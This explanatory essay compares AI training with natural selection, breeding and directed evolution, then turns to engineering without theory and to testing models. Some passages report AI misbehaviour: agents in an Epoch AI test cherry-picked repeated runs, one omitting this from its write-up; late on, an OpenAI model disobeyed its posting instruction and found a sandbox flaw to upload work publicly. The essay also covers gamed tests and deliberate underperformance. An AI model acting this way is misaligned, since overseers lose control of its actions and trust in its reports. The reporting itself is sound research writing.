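Animal breeders also choose a trait, breed for it and find out afterwards what else has changed. They did this successfully for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings without anyone choosing them. People who disagree about how far a model's behaviour can be designed cite both processes, but training resembles them only in some respects.

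### What varies, what selects and what is kept

In natural selection, organisms differ because of random mutations and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. Genes whose carriers leave more offspring become more common, and the process has no goal. Gradient descent, the repeated adjustment of a network's parameters to lower its loss, has an objective that people wrote. Developers also run a slower process, comparing trained models and changing how they build the next one.

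| Process | What varies | What selects | What is kept | Information behind each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes, at random | Survival and reproduction | Genes, but nothing an animal learned | None |
| Selective breeding | Genes, at random | A breeder's choice of parents | Genes | Traits the breeder can see or measure |
| Gradient descent | The parameters of one network | The loss or reward | All the parameters | The slope of the loss for every parameter |
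| Developers' choices | Data, rewards and architecture | Test results | Recipes, and any earlier copy of the model | Tests, theory and past runs |

The first three processes are mathematically closer than the table suggests. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters θ by

Δθ = −η∇L

where L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest and η is the learning rate. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande derived a similar formula for a population under selection:

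Δz = G∇ln W

Here z is the list of average trait values, W is average fitness, and G is a matrix that records how much heritable variation each trait has and how far traits are inherited together. Under Lande's assumptions (roughly, many genes with small effects), selection also moves a population towards higher average fitness, but only along directions in which its members already vary.

Breeders can also use the matrix G to predict the side effects of selection. Suppose two traits each have a heritable variation of 1 and a shared variation of 0.5. A breeder who selects only for the first, with a strength of 0.4, raises it by 0.4 and the second by 0.2. Similarly, a small step of gradient descent that lowers the loss L₁ on a training task changes the loss L₂ on any other task by about −η∇L₁·∇L₂, where η is the learning rate. Performance on the second task improves if the two gradients point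 in similar directions and gets worse if they point in opposite directions. But the gradients change over the many steps of fine-tuning, and a developer can calculate this product only for behaviours they have already listed.

The formulas for evolutionary fitness and a language model's loss don't specify mechanisms such as wings or induction heads. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, calls this indirect acquisition. For example, walking and flying arose as side effects of replication, and robots selected for foraging developed a way to communicate. He expects a skill to be less likely to appear the more indirectly it relates to the rewarded task. He suggests that language models overcome this because their prediction error is a very informative measure of what they know and they have so much text to train on.

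### Grown, not built

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the insides of neural networks, often uses a biological comparison. In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he said that "we don't program, we don't make them, we grow them". He compared the architecture to a scaffold on which circuits grow and the training objective to the light they grow towards.

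In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likens developers to gardeners, who choose the species, the water and the trellis but cannot predict a plant's exact shape. Developers likewise set the conditions of training but cannot predict the mechanisms that result. CSET contrasts language models with cars, whose makers understand them part by part and can replace a broken part with an identical one.

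Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares draw a more alarming conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and in *Resources for Chapter 2*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that AIs violate many of the usual assumptions about human inventions. A Lawfare review lists this among the core dangers they describe. In a later chapter, they argue that developers do not get what they train for. Nobody could easily have predicted the peacock's tail, or predicted ice cream by watching early humans evolve. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict".

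Few people dispute that training produces mechanisms nobody designed, but it doesn't follow that the resulting behaviour is unpredictable. A gardener who plants tomatoes gets tomatoes, and rarely needs to know exactly how the branches will grow. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the stronger claim that the things we can't predict include what an AI will try to do.

Olah's own findings also suggest that growth is more regular than the word implies. In the same interview, he reported that every vision network he had looked at contained curve detectors, which monkeys also have. Researchers found another kind of detector first in artificial networks and only later in mice. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a note he describes as rough and speculative, he compares these recurring features to convergent evolution, as when bats and dolphins separately evolved echolocation.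 If different training runs keep producing the same parts, researchers can learn what to expect from the next one.

### Objections to the comparison

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, thinks evolution is a bad guide to AI development. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to the argument that AI abilities might increase suddenly, as human abilities did. Pope points out that evolution shaped the genome, while people learn most of what they know during their lives. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes over a billion in a 20-year generation, and in most species all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Human culture preserved some of it, and Pope calculates that even if only one part in ten thousand survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

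On this account, the human take-off came from removing an enormous waste, and AI developers have no comparable waste to remove. They put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of discarding billions of learning steps after each small change to the training recipe.

The same distinction weakens the ice-cream example. A modern person's brain learned from scratch in a world with ice cream in it, unlike an ancestral human who finished training and then met something new. Pope compares this to a second training run on different data, and it would be unsurprising if two models trained on different data had different preferences.

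*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, adds that selection can influence behaviour only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. The founders think human learning is a closer parallel to training, because a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They conclude that "You do get what you train for." They also say OpenAI's models became easier to control because the company released them, saw problems and fixed them in later versions.

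These are good reasons not to infer a model's preferences from the history of human evolution, but weaker reasons for confidence in training. The child learns the judgement that everyone around it expresses, whereas the dispute is about behaviour that the training did not demonstrate. Pope expected that training a model to act a certain way would mainly make it act similarly in similar circumstances. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, gradient descent had access to every parameter it was changing, and the model still began to recommend murder. Both behaviours are malicious, so one can call them similar, but the surveyed experts did not see that similarity beforehand.

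Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that training is more like evolution than like human learning. Buckman notes that a network is trained and used in separate periods, while people learn all the time, and that a broadly capable model needs text from the entire internet. Olah's 2021 note also compares the slow training of GPT-3 to evolution, and compares the model's in-context learning to what an animal learns in its lifetime. Pope instead compares evolution to writing the training code. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they support different conclusions, so an argument from evolution depends heavily on which one its author picks.

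The developers' role fits a third comparison, selective breeding. Like a breeder, a developer decides what to select for, inspects the results and tries again. A developer can also do things a breeder cannot, such as add examples of the desired behaviour, intervene in the middle of training or return to an earlier copy of the model.

Evolution may also describe deep learning as a field. In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) propose explaining the field's success by how its population of algorithms has changed over time, instead of by the traits of one recent algorithm. Their account would fit the training recipes that researchers kept because they worked, before anyone knew why.

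### Thompson's circuit

People sometimes set a goal and let a search find the mechanism, which falls between evolution without a goal and full design. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described one such case in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He used a chip made of small logic cells, whose functions and connections are set by a string of bits. The search could use 100 cells, which required 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second by producing a steady high output for one and a steady low output for the other. A human designer would normally include a clock to time the cycles, but Thompson provided none.

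He started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the chip, played the tones and scored the circuit by how far apart its average output voltages were. Higher-scoring strings were more likely to become parents of the next 50, with some mixing and random changes. After two to three weeks and several thousand generations, one circuit could distinguish the tones almost perfectly.

Thompson could not explain how the circuit worked. He could fix about two thirds of the cells at a constant value without affecting the result. Some of the others had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed them. They presumably acted through the chip's power supply or some electromagnetic effect, which digital designers normally try to exclude. The circuit also lost accuracy when he loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, and it worked only over a temperature range of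 about 10 °C.

This fragility arose because Thompson had scored every circuit on one corner of one chip in one laboratory. He and Paul Layzell later scored circuits on several chips at different temperatures and got sturdier designs. They improved the behaviour by changing the conditions of selection, and did not need to fully understand the original circuit first.

### Surprises from digital evolution

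Joel Lehman and dozens of colleagues collected similar stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In many of them, the evolved solutions scored well in ways the researchers had not intended. Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for speed, and some evolved into tall towers that fell over. Westley Weimer's team evolved repairs for faulty software. One "repaired" sorting program returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another program deleted the file of correct answers that the tests used to check its output.

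The case most relevant to testing comes from Charles Ofria's work on self-copying computer programs. He wanted to remove every mutation that made the programs copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. But copying speeds rose again, because the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying when their inputs matched those of the test. He had to make the test inputs resemble the normal ones. When survival depends on a test, the process selects for passing that test, including in ways nobody intended.

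Lehman and colleagues chose these anecdotes because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such searches go wrong. Some of the surprises were also useful. A search for ways a six-legged robot could walk with as little foot contact as possible found a gait with no foot contact, in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

### Directed evolution of enzymes

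Directed evolution is the most successful of these methods as engineering. Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer, shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. An enzyme is a chain of amino acids, and in the early 1990s nobody could reliably calculate which changes to the chain would give it a new function. There were also too many possible changes to test them all. Subtilisin E, a protein-cutting enzyme, has 275 amino acids, and each can be replaced with any of 19 others. That makes 5,225 variants with one change and about 13.6 million with two.

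In *Tuning the Activity of an Enzyme for Unusual Environments*, Keqin Chen and Arnold (1993) wanted to make subtilisin E work in dimethylformamide, a solvent in which it normally performs badly. They made random changes to its gene, had bacteria produce the variants, tested them in the solvent and used the best one as the parent for the next round. The final enzyme had ten changes and was 256 times as efficient as the original in 60% dimethylformamide. The changes were on one face of the enzyme, near the site where the reaction happens. Chen and Arnold could make sense of this pattern afterwards, but they did not need to know it to improve the enzyme.

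The method needs an enzyme that already does a little of what the chemist wants, because otherwise every variant scores zero. Christopher Savile and colleagues (2010) at Codexis and Merck faced that problem when they wanted an enzyme to make the diabetes drug sitagliptin, because their starting enzyme had no detectable effect on the required molecule. They used a computer model to find changes that would enlarge the enzyme's binding pocket, evolved it on a smaller, similar molecule and then moved to the real one. The final enzyme had 27 changes. Partial knowledge of the mechanism helped them find a starting point for the search.

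Arnold's rule for the field, "you get what you screen for", is also a warning. If chemists select an enzyme only for activity, it may become less stable, so they have to test for stability too.

### Belyaev's foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes for tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The team judged young foxes only by how they responded to people, and usually let no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups belonged to the tamest class, which sought human contact and whimpered for attention. By the late 1990s the figure was 70% to 80%.

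The experiment became famous for changes the team had not selected for, such as floppy ears, curled tails and patches of white fur. Belyaev thought that selection for tameness altered the hormones that regulate development, and so changed many traits together. Trut compared the tame foxes with ordinary farmed ones:

| Trait | Tame foxes | Ordinary farmed foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patch on the head | 12.4% | 0.71% |
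| Curled tail | 9.4% | 0.83% |
| Floppy ears | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The difference in floppy ears, the best-known trait, is tiny. Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues raised a wider objection in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some foxes there were already friendly or had white patches decades before Belyaev started. Trut and two colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes' friendliness was nothing like that of the selected line.

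Belyaev selected for tameness, and there is no serious doubt that tameness increased. White patches and curled tails also became more common, but that alone doesn't show that selection for tameness caused the change. In a line descended from few parents, a rare trait can spread by chance, particularly if some of the founders carried it. Evidence from a single tame line has much the same weakness as evidence from a single training run, where the result may depend on the random seed.

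### Which parts of training each case resembles

Thompson's method of producing his circuit is most like reinforcement learning with an automatic score. DeepSeek graded R1-Zero's answers and let training determine the reasoning, much as Thompson graded voltages and let the search determine the wiring. In both cases the result can depend on accidental features of the tests. But Thompson could list the conditions his circuit had to tolerate, such as temperature, whereas nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot.

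Directed evolution resembles the more deliberate training recipes. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem on which every attempt fails, just as a chemist learns nothing from a screen in which every enzyme scores zero. Sun and colleagues used partial credit to get a model started on their puzzles, and Savile and colleagues' smaller molecule served the same purpose. Directed evolution is an encouraging precedent for targeting an ability without a theory of its mechanism. It is less relevant to a model's general conduct, because an enzyme does one job under conditions that a chemist controls.

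Fine-tuning a model for one kind of conduct is closer to breeding foxes for tameness, since both may cause broad changes beyond the one chosen. The evidence is stronger for models because Betley and colleagues could retrain the same model on comparison data. The fox evidence therefore adds little support to the finding that narrow training has wide effects.

None of the three cases looks much like pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous record of what people already know how to do. For that reason, Nolfi suggested in 2023 that models trained only to predict human writing would not acquire abilities unknown to humans. He saw no such limit for systems that learn by trial and error. Developers now train language models in both ways.

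Biology cannot settle how much of a model's behaviour people can design, because it offers a precedent for almost any answer, from the peacock's tail to an enzyme made to order. Lande's formula cannot settle it either, because it predicts side effects only after someone has measured G in the population concerned, and G measured in foxes cannot be used to predict side effects in enzymes. For neural networks, the corresponding measurements have to come from networks. The matrix that Wang and Murfet used to control induction is one example, though only for a very small model.

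## Whether engineering can do without a theory

Engineers have often built useful machines before anyone could explain how they worked. In December 2017 researchers began arguing publicly about whether machine learning could rely on that precedent. Ali Rahimi of Google said that machine learning had become alchemy in a speech at NIPS (now NeurIPS), where he was accepting an award for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier.

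*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) points out that alchemists made many practical discoveries. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) wrote that they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult. They complained that practical success far exceeded understanding. One of their examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. They admired how well it worked but said that nobody understood it.

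They mainly wanted better experiments rather than more mathematics, with researchers running controlled tests, as physicists do, instead of "trying things until they work". One example from the talk shows why. A training run failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers, which seemed to show how fragile the methods were. A colleague then found that the cause was an ordinary bug. The change had rounded one of the optimiser's settings from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Two other examples of fragility did hold up, and in both, adding the same numbers in a different order led training to a very different solution.

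In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Facebook, called the charge of alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory of them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought it dangerous to insist on theory. Researchers had once neglected neural networks for over ten years, even though the networks worked, partly because they lacked mathematical guarantees.

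Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than this suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods speed up progress and said that "math for math's sake won't help". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let newcomers learn what experts knew by intuition. LeCun agreed that understanding was good. But his historical argument should be checked, since it suggests that developers can keep building models by trial and error until someone develops a theory.

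### What steam engineers did without thermodynamics

LeCun is right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from an English coal mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down.

Much of the progress in between came from measurement. In the early 1770s the engineer John Smeaton ran more than a hundred tests on a small experimental engine, changing one feature at a time. The engines he then designed did nearly twice as much work per bushel of coal as typical ones. James Watt measured the steam used by a model engine and found that it was several times the volume of the cylinder. Most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder after cold water had cooled it. He therefore condensed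 the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

Carnot's theory added something that neither man could have measured, a limit on every possible heat engine. In its modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

where the temperatures are in kelvins, counted from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100 °C (373 K) and condenses it at 40 °C (313 K) cannot exceed 16%. Raising the steam to 250 °C (523 K) lifts the limit to 40%. Engineers could now see that higher temperatures were worth pursuing, and that replacing steam with some other vapour could not beat the limit.

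Even then, engineers needed trial and error. In 1893 Rudolf Diesel set out to design an engine from Carnot's principles, which gave him a target for efficiency. His original plan proved unworkable, and he needed about four years of tests to build an engine that turned 26% of the fuel's energy into work, compared with about 10% for typical steam engines.

Building by trial was also dangerous. Boilers on American steamboats exploded more than 200 times between 1816 and 1848 and killed over 2,500 people. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to heat and burst boilers to find out why. Its experiments ruled out some popular explanations, such as the idea that overheated boilers turned water into explosive hydrogen. Rahimi and Recht were asking for this kind of rigour, and the institute achieved it without a complete theory of heat.

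Engineers working by trial and error can tell that a boiler is bad when it bursts. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* compares alchemy to cryptography before Claude Shannon's work and the invention of public-key methods, when failures were harder to detect. A cipher that nobody is known to have broken may be secure, or enemies may be secretly reading the messages. Modern cryptographers therefore try to prove that breaking a system would require solving a problem they believe to be hard. Both situations arise with language models, since trials can show that a model writes working code but not that it never writes harmful code.

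### Wings, propellers and scale models

The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without knowing why wings produce lift, but they did not work by guessing. They used a standard formula:

lift = k × S × V² × C

The Wright brothers calculated lift with the formula L = kSV²C, where S is the area of the wing, V is the air speed, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant that engineers had long taken to be 0.005 in the units of the day. Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 lifted much less than the formula predicted. The brothers worked out that k was nearer 0.0033, so the accepted value overstated lift by about half. They then built a small wind tunnel and measured C for many wing shapes, and their next glider flew well.

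The physicist Ludwig Prandtl and his colleagues in Göttingen later supplied much of the missing theory. They showed, for example, that the drag an ideal wing creates by producing lift has a coefficient of C²/(πA), where C is the lift coefficient and A is the square of the wingspan divided by the wing's area. Doubling A while keeping C the same halves this part of the drag, so a designer can calculate the benefit of a longer, narrower wing without building one.

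Theory also corrected the trials themselves. Designers before the First World War favoured thin wings, partly because thin wings did better in small, slow wind tunnels. At full size, thick wings could work better. The difference arises because the pattern of airflow depends on the Reynolds number,

Re = density × speed × length / viscosity

and a small model in ordinary air has too low a value. In the early 1920s American government engineers built a tunnel that compressed its air to 20 atmospheres. A model at one twentieth of full size then had the same Reynolds number as the real aircraft at the same speed. Nobody could calculate turbulent flow from first principles, but the engineers knew which quantity to match.

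Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, describes a related case in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In 1916 the available theories of propellers were too inaccurate to design with, so William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University decided to take measurements instead. They described a propeller's shape by five parameters, including the width of the blades and their pitch (roughly, how steeply they are angled). Three values of one parameter and two of each of the others gave 48 combinations, and they tested a wooden model of each in a wind tunnel.

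The models were three feet across, so applying the results to full-size propellers required a rule. Propellers of the same shape have nearly the same efficiency at the same value of V/(nD), where V is the forward speed, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. For an aircraft flying at 90 miles an hour (132 feet per second) with a nine-foot propeller turning 20 times a second, V/(nD) is 132/(20 × 9), or 0.73. A three-foot model turning at the same rate has the same value in a wind of 30 miles an hour.

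Vincenti calls this method parameter variation. It lets engineers get the data they need when no usable theory exists, and he distinguishes it from blind trial and error. Durand and Lesley still had to know which parameters mattered and how to relate a model to a full-size propeller. With that knowledge, they produced charts that could help a designer choose a propeller for an aircraft that nobody had built.

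### Tuning a small model for a large one

Developers of language models constantly use parameter variation. Hoffmann and colleagues varied model size and the amount of training data to obtain the Chinchilla scaling law. Engineers also vary hyperparameters, the settings they fix for a training run, such as the learning rate and batch size. They cannot afford to vary these on their largest models, so they need a counterpart to V/(nD).

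The best settings can change with a network's size. The learning rate, η, is one example. Suppose each number in a layer is a sum of n contributions, where n is the network's width. With a common type of optimiser, each training step changes every weight by about η. These changes tend to push in the same direction, so they shift the sum by about n × η. Doubling the width without changing η therefore doubles the shift, so a learning rate that suited the small network may be too high for the large one.

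The solution for these layers is to set η = η₀/n, where η₀ is a constant found by tuning. If a rate of 0.003 works best at a width of 256, the corresponding rate at a width of 8,192, which is 32 times larger, is about 0.0001. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out such rules for the different kinds of layer, including how large the initial random weights should be, in a scheme called the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

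*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains where the rules come from. Yang and Hu studied training as the network's width goes to infinity. Setting aside cases where training is unstable or the network learns nothing, they found only two kinds of behaviour. In one, the network's internal representations barely move from their random starting values. In the other, which μP produces, the representations change as the network learns, as most tasks require.

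The rules work in practice. When researchers trained transformers of several widths on Wikipedia articles, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard rules but stayed nearly constant under μP. In a larger test in 2022, Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining it.

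This is one of the clearest cases in deep learning of theory reducing trial and error. But the derivation concerns infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it does not fully explain why transfer works so well at ordinary widths. Engineers can also use the rules only to keep training stable, not to predict what the model will learn.

Measurement can serve a similar purpose. Some developers find the best learning rate at several small model sizes and fit a formula to the results. Lourie and colleagues write that many methods of transferring settings from small models to large ones work reasonably well, and suggest that this is because larger models are less sensitive to their settings. If so, μP may succeed partly because large models work well with a wide range of settings.

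### How many trials a scaling law takes

Lourie and colleagues needed 256 configurations, or combinations of hyperparameters, at each model size to get an accurate scaling law. Part of the reason is that in models with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million parameters.

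The last column of the table uses the first of those percentages to calculate how often a random search would miss that range altogether.

| Configurations per size | Scaling law | Chance of no near-optimal run at 4 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible | 72% |
| 16 | Not yet reliable | 27% |
| 64 | Visible, but extrapolates poorly | 0.5% |
| 256 | Accurate | Practically zero |

With four tries, then, the best small model is usually badly tuned, and the points on the graph reflect bad luck as much as size. Other choices mattered less. Researchers have argued over how to count a model's parameters, but all six ways of counting gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the law's prediction error by 98%, although the law was recognisable without it.

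Larger models also have fewer settings that matter independently. Lourie and colleagues estimate that the error left after M random tries shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. If γ is 4, quadrupling the number of tries only halves the error. If γ is 1, as it was in their larger models, the same increase cuts it to a sixteenth.

The models that need the most tuning also take the least compute to train. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used this to revisit whether a transformer should normalise its signals before or after each main processing step. The original transformer normalised them afterwards. Researchers proposed the other order in 2018, an influential study in 2019 found mixed results, and a theoretical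 analysis largely settled the matter in 2020 by showing that normalising first gives better gradients at the start of training.

Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer by training about 1,500 small models, using as much compute as training four or five models with a billion parameters each. Models that normalised first were easier to tune and improved faster with size over the range tested. This is a good example of using parameter variation in place of a theory, though the experimenters already knew the accepted answer.

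The example also shows a weakness, because when the two scaling laws were extended far beyond the measured sizes, the winner depended on an assumption about the lowest possible loss. Normalising first stayed ahead if both designs had the same lowest loss, but normalising afterwards eventually won if each had its own. Measurements of small models provide little information about that lowest loss, and independent estimates of it varied widely.

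A larger restriction is that the method works only while the training data stay fixed, because loss doesn't reliably predict capability across different data. Durand and Lesley could describe a propeller with five parameters, but nobody has a comparable description of a trillion tokens of text. Choosing the text is one of the main ways developers target an ability.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

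Simon and colleagues think a theory of deep learning is already emerging, and they offer five lines of evidence. They admit that developers still find most training methods by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice. But they expect a "learning mechanics" that would describe training roughly as mechanics describes the motion of objects. They see the obstacle as complexity rather than hidden information, because researchers can inspect every parameter, gradient and training example.

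The first consists of simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly. A deep linear network, for example, is an ordinary network without the steps that let it represent curves. In suitable conditions, it learns each component of a task separately. If s is the strength of a component in the data and a is how much of it the network has learned, a two-layer network follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

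with time in suitable units. Growth is slow while a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. With s = 1 and a starting at one millionth, the network takes 5.8 units of time to learn the first 10% and only 2.2 more to reach 90%. A component twice as strong is learned about twice as fast. This is a plateau followed by a rise, derived from the equations of training, and the formula says in advance when the rise will come. But it applies to a network far simpler than a language model, and to components that the researchers can calculate from the data.

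The second line of evidence comes from treating networks as infinitely large, as in the derivation of μP. Physicists similarly derive the ideal gas law by assuming an unlimited number of molecules, then apply it to the gas in a real container.

The third is simple laws found by measurement. Besides the scaling laws, Simon and colleagues describe the "edge of stability". If the loss is a valley with curvature h across it, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. When h is greater than 2/η (200 at a learning rate of 0.01), each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that used the whole dataset for each step, the steepest curvature typically rose to about 2/η and then stayed near it, although one might have expected training to break down there. Theorists can now explain much of why it stays there, but not why it rises in realistic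 networks.

The fourth line is the study of hyperparameters, which includes μP and a rule that doubling the learning rate and batch size while halving the number of steps leaves training almost unchanged.

Different networks often learn similar things. Two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language models become more like those of vision models as both improve. These similarities suggest that a theory of one system could apply to many. However, recent work shows that how much representations converge depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

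### What the theory would leave out

Simon and colleagues argue that theorists might succeed now, after decades of work on neural networks, because large modern networks give them new regularities to explain, experiments provide quick checks, and most sciences took decades to mature. They also reply to the objection that language models are too complicated, arguing that a theory of one part can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole, as μP has been.

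These answers make some theory likely, but they do not show that it will be broad or useful. Much of the existing work explains regularities that experimenters already found. μP is the strongest practical success, but simpler calculations or measurement can give much of the same result. Scaling-law exponents are a fair test of theory, and Simon and colleagues say that no framework can yet reliably predict them from the data and the architecture in realistic settings.

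Learning mechanics also works at a different level from most questions about emergent behaviour, because it deals mainly with aggregate quantities such as the average loss. Its supporters do not expect it to describe everything. They compare it to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect learning mechanics to be furthest from this psychological level. A physicist who understands how every neuron conducts electricity still cannot tell what a person believes. Similarly, a complete theory of the loss might not predict whether a model trained on insecure code will give harmful advice.

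Some sceptics would put the effort into a theory of data instead, since what a model can do depends so much on the text it learned from. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary but think it must be combined with a theory of how networks learn. They seem right, because the same text can produce different results in different architectures, as Chan and colleagues found when they replaced a transformer with recurrent networks. One goal of learning mechanics is to develop tools for predicting how to design datasets. Such tools would help developers target behaviour much more directly than better learning rates do.

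### Agents that run the experiments

AI agents can now write training code, run experiments and analyse the results with little supervision. If they make trials easy enough to run, developers might not need a theory. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether agents can invent a training method by themselves.

Epoch AI asked two models to devise a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. It gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method was slow, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts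 of training time. Even that gain seems to have come from methods the model already knew. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up. If a method has no effect and its scores vary randomly around a mean, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above that mean. This error is easier to make when trials are easy to run. A higher score alone is not evidence that a method works, a problem Rahimi and Recht had already raised about people.

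Newer models did better but still did not match SDPO, although their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, apparently from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Knowing the central idea was evidently not enough, because the agents also had to get the details right.

This was one task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Agents are already more useful for improving known methods. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. They started from 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. None found a fundamentally new method, but Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Opus 5, did dramatically better than the rest by working with techniques similar to published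 ones. This approach is close to what Durand and Lesley did, and cheaper labour makes it much more practical.

But the number of possible combinations grows faster than costs are likely to fall. Trying every combination of three values for ten settings takes 3^10, or 59,049, runs. If every run became ten times cheaper, a developer could add only two more settings for the same money. A good theory can remove settings from the search, as the ratio V/(nD) let Durand and Lesley avoid testing every speed and diameter separately. Even with cheaper small runs, developers still need to know which results will carry over to a large model.

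Agents might produce the theory as well. Simon and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning on its own, and expected people to remain involved. Pachocki describes AI solving long-open mathematical problems, which makes that prediction less secure. However, a theory of training has to match experimental results, and software that verifies proofs cannot check whether an agent reported all its runs.

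## What developers do when they cannot know in advance what a model will do

Companies are training their next models without waiting for a theory to predict what those models will do. They test each model after training and use the results to decide who may use it and under what conditions. How well this protects people depends on how much the tests can reveal.

### What testing can establish

Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. CSET gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. If testers cannot write such a prompt by hand, a computer search may still find one.

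Even on a single fixed task, a run of failures doesn't show that a model can't succeed. A model with a true success rate of 3% would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.97^100), so testers who see 100 straight failures can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, users who tried the same task 10,000 times would succeed about 300 times. In general, after n failures in a row, the true success rate could still be roughly 3/n.

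That calculation assumes that users will prompt the model in the same way as the testers and give it the same tools, but users often find better prompts or tools. Chain-of-thought reasoning, which people discovered after GPT-3's release, is the best-documented case. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues took a version of GPT-3 that was already on the market and added "Let's think step by step" to problems from GSM8K, the test of school mathematics. The score rose from 10.4% to 40.7% with no change to the model, so even a careful tester who had not thought of that sentence would have greatly underestimated the model's ability.

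A model's refusals can hide an ability, so Anthropic ran some of its tests for dangerous abilities on a version of Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards. It also checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested, and whether it did badly on purpose.

None of this helps with behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. When a limited number of staff began using the model, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured.

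In one exercise, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model, a task that is also a public contest. It was told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. But the contest's instructions told entrants to post on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then uploaded its work. Other entrants copied the method before OpenAI could withdraw it.

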